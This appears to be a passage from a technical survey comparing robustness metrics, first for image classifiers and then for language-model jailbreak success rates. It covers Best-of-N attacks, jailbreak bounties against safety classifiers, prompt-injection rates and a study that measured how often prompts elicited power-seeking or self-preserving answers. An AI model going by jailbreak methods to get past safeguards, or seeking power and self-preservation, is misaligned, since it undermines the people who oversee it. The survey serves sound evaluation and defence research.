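The benchmark's three kinds of noise (uniform, normal and Laplace) also change each color value independently, which weather doesn't do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested networks on 15 kinds of image corruption. Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and blur but reduced it in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.3%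 of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. Training on normally distributed noise also reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast, so neither method replaces training on the conditions in which a camera will be used.

Later evidence from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) suggests that specialized training can do somewhat better even on pixel noise. Two of the three researchers also worked on PRBench. Their method searches for harmful changes with noisy gradient steps, then gives the most damaging ones slightly less weight in training, whereas ordinary adversarial training weights every example equally.

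| Training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness at 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

The gain is small at a noise level of 0.1 and 3.6 points at 0.2. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it is 12.9 points at 0.2. The advantage is smaller over better kinds of adversarial training, the best of which scores 78.8% on CIFAR-10 at 0.2. The last column is more relevant to the dispute. Accuracy under PGD fell by 13 points while resistance to noise rose, so the two kinds of resistance can move in opposite directions even among networks that all trained on harmful changes.

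### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Suppose an image lies near a flat decision boundary, and each of its numbers gets independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. As in the running example, only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters, and that part is normal with standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance r, the error rate under noise is therefore

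μ = Φ(−r/σ), which gives r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(1%) is about −2.33. Ford and colleagues use this to turn an error rate under noise into a distance. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away.

The number of dimensions affects only the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. In three dimensions this length is 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is about 5.5. An image can therefore fail on only 1% of random changes of length about 5.5 and still fail under a chosen change 24 times shorter. In the running example, 3.9% of inputs fail on more than 1% of such random changes. These are exactly the inputs that are within 0.23 of the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

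In principle, a linear classifier's resistance to attack can be calculated from its error rate under random noise, but these error rates are too small to measure easily. To show that the boundary is more than 0.5 away with σ = 0.1, a tester would have to establish an error rate below Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million.

PRBench has an even larger mismatch, because the noise and the attack share a limit of 8/255 on each color value. Uniform noise within that limit has a standard deviation of 0.018 in any one direction. If a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, an attacker who changes each by the full 8/255 can move the image 1.74 toward it, which is 96 standard deviations of the noise. We should therefore expect a score of 99% under noise and 0% under attack when the boundary is fairly close.

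In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared the length of the shortest harmful change, which is the distance to the decision boundary, with the largest radius at which random changes flip the classifier's answer no more than a fixed share of the time. They proved that for linear classifiers the radius is larger than the distance by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the input dimension.

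Their example uses square images that contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. A small amount *a* is added to every pixel in the images with vertical lines and subtracted from every pixel in the others. A linear classifier can sort the images perfectly by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line. In a 5-by-5 image with *a* = 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 can move the image to the boundary, a Euclidean distance of only 0.05. Because the classifier makes no errors on clean images, testing it on them doesn't reveal the nearby boundary either.

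### What noise errors can prove

Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where errors were further away than predicted.

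Individual images can depart much more from the predicted distance. In one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found an image classified as a poodle at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found a different error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance, which the noisy copies had not revealed.

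A theorem covers boundaries of every shape, but it concerns noisy copies of an image instead of the original. If a share μ of the noisy copies, below one half, are errors, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary with the same μ keeps errors farther away than a flat one. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

Testing a network with random noise gives a firm conclusion about chosen changes only when the noise causes errors. If the network fails on 1% of noisy images, small chosen changes must be able to make it fail on many more of them. But even a network that never fails under noise may have thin regions of errors next to every image, which random changes almost never hit.

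Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on proposed defenses. They tested several ImageNet defenses that had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on. None improved accuracy under noise, so the check would have exposed them. But a defense can pass the check and still fail against chosen changes. The CVaR network in PRBench resists 68% of random changes at a noise level of 0.12, compared with 47% for the ordinary network, but fails on every image under AutoAttack. The check can also reject a defense that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more resistant to small chosen changes but did no better under noise.

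### Between noise and attack

Random noise and a worst-case attack are the two ends of a range. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, explores the middle by biasing random changes toward a direction that an attack has found. The method has three steps:

1. Run an attack on the image and record the direction v of the change it finds, as a vector of length 1.
2. Draw normal noise with standard deviation 1 in every dimension and add κ · v to it, where κ sets the strength of the bias.
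3. Rescale the sum to the size of the original attack, and repeat to see how often such changes cause an error.

When κ = 0, the direction is random, and as κ grows, the changes approach the attack. Rossolini proposes the fourth root of the number of dimensions as a reference value for κ, about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for ImageNet. At that value, an image's failure rate still correlates fairly well with its failure rate under pure noise.

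The table gives results for ResNet-50, a larger network, on 2,000 ImageNet images with changes of up to 8/255. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, while PGD takes 20. Rossolini's directional noisy attack follows gradients averaged over ten noisy copies of the current image, which favors directions surrounded by others that also cause errors.

| Attack | Success rate | Failure rate at the reference bias | κ needed for a 25% failure rate |
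|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Fast gradient sign | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Directional noisy | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD succeeds on every image, but random changes biased slightly toward its direction cause errors only 3.1% of the time. The rate is almost five times as high for the attack with the lowest success rate. PGD's success rate is therefore a poor guide to which images are at risk from noise, and the other two attacks are more useful. Random search is not a substitute for any of the three, since Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes per image and, at small budgets, still found far fewer errors than the attacks did.

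Rossolini concludes that standard attacks mostly exploit narrow, brittle failures. The comparison between attacks supports this, since all three had the same network to work with and PGD chose directions with fewer errors around them. But a low failure rate at the reference bias isn't enough on its own to show that a failure is narrow. The running example has a flat boundary with nothing but errors behind it, and it behaves in much the same way:

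| Bias κ | Movement toward the boundary, for a step of length 0.5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 on average | 2.3% |
| 7.4 (the reference value) | 0.07 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| 55 | 0.35 | 5.0% |
| No limit (the attack) | 0.50 | 6.7% |

The full attack breaks an extra 4.4% of inputs, and only about a ninth to a twelfth of these fail at the reference bias. In high dimensions, even a biased random step is mostly perpendicular to the direction it is biased towards.

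The experiments also suggest that a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, may help identify images at risk from noise. With a bias of 5, nearly all the images with high failure rates were ones the network had initially classified with low confidence. With a bias of 50 or more, many confident answers failed as well, so high confidence does not show that an image is safe from an attacker.

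### Randomized smoothing

One way to turn behavior under noise into a worst-case guarantee is to make the noise part of the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify x, g adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer.

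Suppose f gives the top answer on at least a share p₁ of noisy copies and any other answer on at most a share p₂. Then no change to x shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer of g. If f answers "dog" on at least 99% of copies with σ = 0.25, and any other class on at most 1%, then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. That covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. With two classes, suppose f is right on a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker moves x by δ. The whole cloud of copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that are right on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of right answers falls to

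Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ),

which stays above one half, and so keeps the majority, as long as |δ| is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other f does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network. It is also the best possible, because f might really have that flat boundary.

This is the same distance as in the noise calculation above, with the share of right answers in place of the share of errors. In that calculation it was the distance to a flat boundary of f, but g cannot change its answer within this distance whatever shape the boundary of f has.

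The guarantee doesn't extend to f, so a developer who measures f's accuracy on noisy copies and then deploys f has no protection. Suppose f has a thin spike of wrong answers that comes within 0.01 of x. Noise almost never lands in the spike, so f can be right on 99% of copies and still fail under a chosen change of length 0.01. The spike has almost no effect on the majority vote, so g is safe. f and g are the same only for a linear classifier, where R equals the true distance to the boundary, so smoothing the running example would leave its worst-case risk at 6.7%.

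The noise also has to be much longer than the changes it guards against. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, or 28 times the budget of 0.5. Noise as weak as PRBench's main level would certify very little, since normal noise with the same standard deviation of 0.018 gives a radius of only 0.04 when 99% of the answers are right.

Strong noise makes images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy. These are the results on ImageNet, with the best σ that Cohen and colleagues found for each radius:

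| Noise σ | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy of g | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet images, because it just requires running the network, while other methods had to analyze every layer.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, p₁ is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes at least 301 copies, even if they all agree. With 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.95, but each certificate requires 100,000 runs of the network.

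The guarantee also covers only ℓ2 changes, and its radii are too small to cover the ℓ∞ budget used on the leaderboards. Changing every pixel value in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

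## What attack success rates mean for language models

A certified radius is useful only if we can measure how far an attacker has moved the input, and there is no agreed way to measure this for prompts. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can reword the whole request, translate it or spread it over several messages. Without a budget ε to limit these changes, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. This rate is still an average, so the same disagreement arises over which cases it averages over and which others an attacker could choose.

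### What the rate averages

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, split an attempt into three steps. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the model answers, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether the answer is harmful. All three steps can involve chance. The usual figure, ASR@1, comes from one attempt at each request on a fixed list:

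ASR@1 = average of θᵢ over the requests,

where θᵢ is the probability that one attempt at request i succeeds. Each θᵢ is itself an average over the prompts that the attack might produce, the answers that the model might give and the judge's possible verdicts.

A real attacker can often replace these averages with maximums. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can choose the request with the highest θᵢ. One who needs a particular answer can't change the request, but can use the wording that works best. Both can also repeat the request and ignore refusals. ASR@N accounts for repeated attempts by counting a request as broken if at least one of N attempts succeeds.

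The measured success rate depends partly on the choice of judge, which the attacker doesn't control. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 attempts per request, the rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another.

### Two models with the same rate

Suppose a list has 100 harmful requests. Model A gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts, whatever the request. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one of the requests and never to the other 99. Both have an ASR@1 of 1%. The table gives each attacker's chance of success, assuming independent attempts.

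| Attacker | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries a randomly drawn request once | 1% | 1% |
| Tries a randomly drawn request 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Wants any harmful answer and tries every request once | 63% | 100% |
| Needs answers to ten particular requests and tries each 100 times | 1% | 0% |

Model B is safer than model A against attackers with a fixed goal, but less safe against attackers who will accept any answer. More tries widen the gap in the last row. With 459 tries at each of the ten requests, an attacker gets all ten answers from model A about 90% of the time but never gets all ten from model B.

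If tries are independent and ASR@1 is r, ASR@N ranges from r to 1 − (1 − r)^N. It is highest when every request is equally vulnerable, because otherwise many of the extra tries go to requests the attacker has already broken. A published single-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any rate from 1% to 63% after 100 tries.

### Predicting many tries from a few

To narrow this range, Feng and colleagues estimate how vulnerability varies between requests. They assume that the θᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For large N,

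ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The requests that survive N tries are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and their share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are almost safe, so additional tries help the attacker slowly. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as giving fast growth, which contradicts their formula.)

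With an average rate of 1% and α = 0.4, the success rate is about 40% after 100 tries and 73% after 1,000. With the same average and α = 0.1, the rates fall to about 22% and 37%.

The method makes n attempts at each request, finds the α and β that best explain the number of successes, and extrapolates from the measured rate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

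Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the formula for independent tries to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns zero risk to any request with no successes in 100 tries, but a request with a true success rate of one in 300 has a 72% chance of no successes in 100 tries and only a 4% chance of none in 1,000.

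Which attack worked better sometimes depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization started out behind one that uses a specially trained model. It had taken the lead by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other attack. A developer who ranked the two by ASR@1 would have worked first on the one that is less dangerous over many tries.

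The extrapolation is only tenfold, and the fitted curve applies only to the same attack, model, judge and kind of request. The Beta distribution also implies that the attack eventually succeeds on every request, so it can't describe model B or a request that a model will never answer.

The assumption of independent tries is a bigger problem. In a June report on frontier models, AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed attack templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time across roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after a refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. A curve fitted to the fixed-template results would have missed this danger, however many tries it allowed for.

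AI4I adds that even small rates produce a steady stream of harmful answers when a model handles millions of conversations a day. The number of harmful answers also depends on how many conversations are attacks. If 5% of a million daily conversations were jailbreak attempts, the share in Creo and colleagues' data, and 0.2% of those succeeded, the model would give about 100 harmful answers a day.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

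Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release them to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries:

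- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once.

Behavior frequency has the same form as Robey and colleagues' probabilistic risk, with τ as the tolerance. Aggregate risk can be high even when the other two are low. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

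The forecasts rely on a regularity in the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) usually falls by about the same factor each time n increases tenfold.

Suppose Q is 10^(−6) for 100 queries and 10^(−4) for 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, Q will be about 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure, and so would have no warning of this increase.

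In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. As a baseline, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the values. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

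| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest values | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so these estimates are useful only as rough warnings. The new method did err on the safe side more often than the log-normal curve, underestimating the worst-query risk 34% of the time compared with 72%.

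Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

The method also applies when there is no attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve.

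This second setting suits the method better, because the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Worst-query risk is the highest value among n random draws, which may be far below the maximum over all possible prompts. An attacker who learns from refusals can find prompts that the query-writing model would almost never produce.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit but point out that searching for failures has drawbacks too. A search may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong kind of input. Forecasts from random draws are therefore more useful for estimating accidents, while searches are more useful for estimating what an attacker could do.

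### Outputs too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to find by repeated sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this problem on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, much as Webb and colleagues did for image classifiers. They estimate how often a random input makes the model output one particular token (a word or part of a word). The model always outputs its most likely token, so only the input is random.

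Rare outputs matter because a deployed model may receive far more inputs than it was trained on, and an attacker can make a rare input common by choosing it.

Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually find nothing.

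The two most accurate methods use importance sampling, which here means drawing more often from inputs likely to produce the token. One adjusts each input position separately and worked better on smaller models. The other changes one token at a time while accounting for the rest of the input, which helped on larger models.

A third method works without finding any input that produces the token. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the token. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

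*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the third method can be biased because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Suppose both parts are unusually large in magnitude on the same one input in 1,000, with independent signs. They are then both large and positive on one input in 4,000. After the method shuffles the pairs, this happens only once in 4 million, so the estimate is a thousand times too low.

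Even so, Wu and Hilton want better methods of this kind, because importance sampling works only if someone can find a failing input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting it from a random input is easy to calculate. Garg and colleagues constructed a similar situation, in which harmful inputs exist but no one can find them.

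The choice of estimation method also affects training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations could reduce failures that no search has found. So far the evidence covers only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, while harmful behavior usually involves long answers or a series of actions.

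### Adversarial training on more varied prompts

Training a model on known failures may leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They blame training sets that cover too little of the range of prompts people might write.

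Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually refining it, to produce varied and plausible pairs of prompts and answers. They combine these with adversarial changes to the numerical vectors that represent the text inside the model, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

Hu and colleagues call this "distributional adversarial training". They try to represent the ordinary distribution of prompts more fully, then apply a worst-case change to the examples. Their objective is closer to the standard definition, with a better sample of starting inputs. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues' distributionally robust training guards against a shifted distribution.

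### A filter with the same error rate but harder to defeat

An early experiment shows how an average can fail to reflect an improvement in security. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a language model that continues short stories. The filter had to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt, and they treated every miss as a catastrophe.

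The researchers trained the first version of the filter on ordinary stories, then added failures from three rounds of attacks. People wrote the first set of attacks by hand, a language model paraphrased those to make the second, and people made the third with a tool that suggested word changes. The table compares the first and last versions of the filter.

| Measure | First filter | After all three rounds |
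|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time for a person to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time for a person to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter had become about twice as hard to defeat, but its miss rate on ordinary stories showed no improvement. The test was too small to show much either way, since two misses in 2,447 snippets describing injuries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues had to label 100,033 snippets to find those 2,447, and they would have had to label roughly two million to show reliably that the miss rate had halved.

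Time to find a failure has its own weakness, because it depends on who is looking. Against the later filters, the contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied a character's death. The researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the filters using different tactics. Also, 26 minutes is not long for an attacker who needs only one success.

### The search for a universal jailbreak

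Anthropic used both methods to test a much stronger filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that check a user's prompt and the model's answer for information about weapons of mass destruction. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field.

The focus is on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same strategy works at every step.

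To measure the average case, Anthropic tested the guarded model on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the training data, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The model blocked more than 95% of them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

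These two results come from different systems. The human attackers targeted a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The 95% figure comes from a later version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic had not shown that a single system had both the prototype's resistance to attack and the later version's small increase in refusals.

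The average also depends heavily on which attempts go into it. On a sample of the prompts from the search, a model with no safety training gave answers that counted as harmful only 16% of the time. The participants had often changed the questions so much to get past the filter that the answers were no longer useful. Safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Attacks on a safety-trained model without classifiers succeeded 14% of the time with these prompts and 86% of the time with the fixed list, although the grading rules also differed.

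A public challenge in February 2025 produced a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate that participants spent about 3,700 hours before someone passed all eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won prizes, one of them for a universal jailbreak. The average risk per chat was almost zero, but the team with the universal jailbreak could have reused its strategy on every question.

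### Scoring the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems by how often people found a "high-risk vulnerability", a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little compute to decide which conversations to examine more closely. The production version replaces that classifier with a check of the model's internal activations, which needs even less compute.

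| System | Queries in the search | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty rules and target questions also changed between the tests.

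The zero result for the two-stage system applies only to the bounty program. Expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The program's more than half a million queries therefore missed a weakness that better-equipped people could find.

Anthropic also used an average, but for the narrower purpose of comparing classifier designs. It ran different designs on about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier attacks and measured the attack success rate, which was as low as about 1.4% for a single activation check. Such a test is quick and repeatable, so it works well for choosing between designs. It can't show how attackers would respond to the chosen design, so people then attacked the complete system.

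Even a successful jailbreak may not be very useful to the attacker. Two attacks that disguised the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. A success rate that counted every harmful-looking answer equally would overstate what such attacks achieve. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that degrade the answers less.

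### What current system cards report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Some of the headline figures are averages over a fixed set of requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that Astra did not refuse succeeded, and tries were independent, an attacker with 20 tries per request could succeed on between 8.5% and 83% of the requests. The low figure applies if the same requests always succeed, and the high figure if every request is equally likely to succeed on each try.

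OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which discusses whether the model's good behavior carries over to new situations. The update states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports separate tests of single requests, longer conversations and work as an agent, and their results can differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved both results, so the rate also depends on where people use the model.

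The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports success by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks with hidden instructions (prompt injection) failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

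If every test case had been equally vulnerable and attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. It took about 200 attempts to reach that rate, which suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others. With α set to about 0.29 to match both figures, Feng and colleagues' formula predicts a success rate of about 87% after 1,000 attempts.

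## What each definition accepts as a defense

Limiting each attacker to ten attempts would keep them far below the 200 attempts that gave the 78.6% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6. But it would not change the 17.8% success rate for a single attempt, so whether the limit counts as a defense depends on which rate defines the risk. The same is true of most measures a developer might take.

In the table, a measure counts as a defense under a definition if it lowers the error rate that the definition describes. Some measures count only under the condition shown.

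| Measure | Worst change to each input | Attacker picks and repeats the input | Pooled budget | Random change | Weighted by attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No, often harmful | Yes | Sometimes | Above the break-even share |
| Certified classifier | Yes, with proof | No | If the radii far exceed the budget | Yes, within the radius | Above the break-even share |
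| Randomized inference | Sometimes, on average over draws | Fewer errors in total, but easier to get one | Sometimes, on average over draws | If the model votes over many draws | Above the break-even share |
| Detection with refusal | If refusals aren't errors | Slows the search | If refusals aren't errors | If refusals aren't errors | If false alarms are rare |
| Query limits and bans | No | Yes | No | No | If they reduce attacks |
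| Retraining after drift | Only restores the old score | If updates outpace attackers | Yes | If the new data include the new conditions | Yes |
| Lower clean error | Slightly | If failed tries are costly | Slightly | Yes | Yes, most when attacks are rare |
| Doing nothing | No | No, but often better than adversarial training | No | If the noise is weak | Best below the break-even share |

### The less obvious entries

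Query limits leave the pointwise risk unchanged because its formula does not include the number of tries. In the running example, the pointwise risk is 6.7% whether the attacker can send ten inputs or ten million. A limit does reduce the risk from the test set attack. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs has a 90% chance of finding a mistake in 100 tries, but a 21% chance in ten. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban people the first time they try to upload a pornographic image, which would leave about one failed try per account.

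Noise training passes a probabilistic test but fails a worst-case one, as the PRBench results showed. It also fails under a pooled budget, because a pooled attacker can always use the pointwise attack. Under the weighted definition, it does no better than ordinary training, because the noise-trained network's clean error is slightly higher and its error under attack is still 100%.

A certificate can give almost no protection against a pooled attacker. Suppose a classifier is correct on every input, and a proof shows that no change of up to 0.5 alters any answer. Its pointwise risk at a budget of 0.5 is zero. But if changes just over 0.5 would alter the answers, an attacker with a pooled budget of 0.5 and p = 1 could cause errors on almost all inputs. If the proof covered changes of up to 2, the same attacker could cause errors on at most a quarter of them.

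Retraining shortens the distance a distributional guarantee has to cover. If inputs drift by up to 0.05 a month, the worst average error in the running example with p = 2 is 28% after ten months but only about 13% after four. A developer who retrains every four months can use the lower figure if each new model is as good as the last. Retraining can also help against repeated mistakes, and Goodfellow suggests combining it with query limits so that attackers can't find mistakes faster than updates remove them.

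The benefit of refusing to answer depends on how the evaluation counts refusals. The abstention band in the running example lowered the risk if only wrong answers counted, but raised it if refusals counted too. Goodfellow notes that refusing can be acceptable for a spam filter, because the filter can treat a message as spam whenever it declines to classify it. Carlini and colleagues point out that some systems are allowed to refuse adversarial inputs but must still classify noisy ones. They recommend reporting how much clean accuracy a system loses at different refusal thresholds.

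Whether a detector works also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the detector, the defender can train it on examples of the attack. If attackers can study the detector first, it is much less likely to work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, cite work in which researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues note that papers on detectors are often unclear about who moves first, and think that some of the broken detectors might still be useful when the attacker has to.

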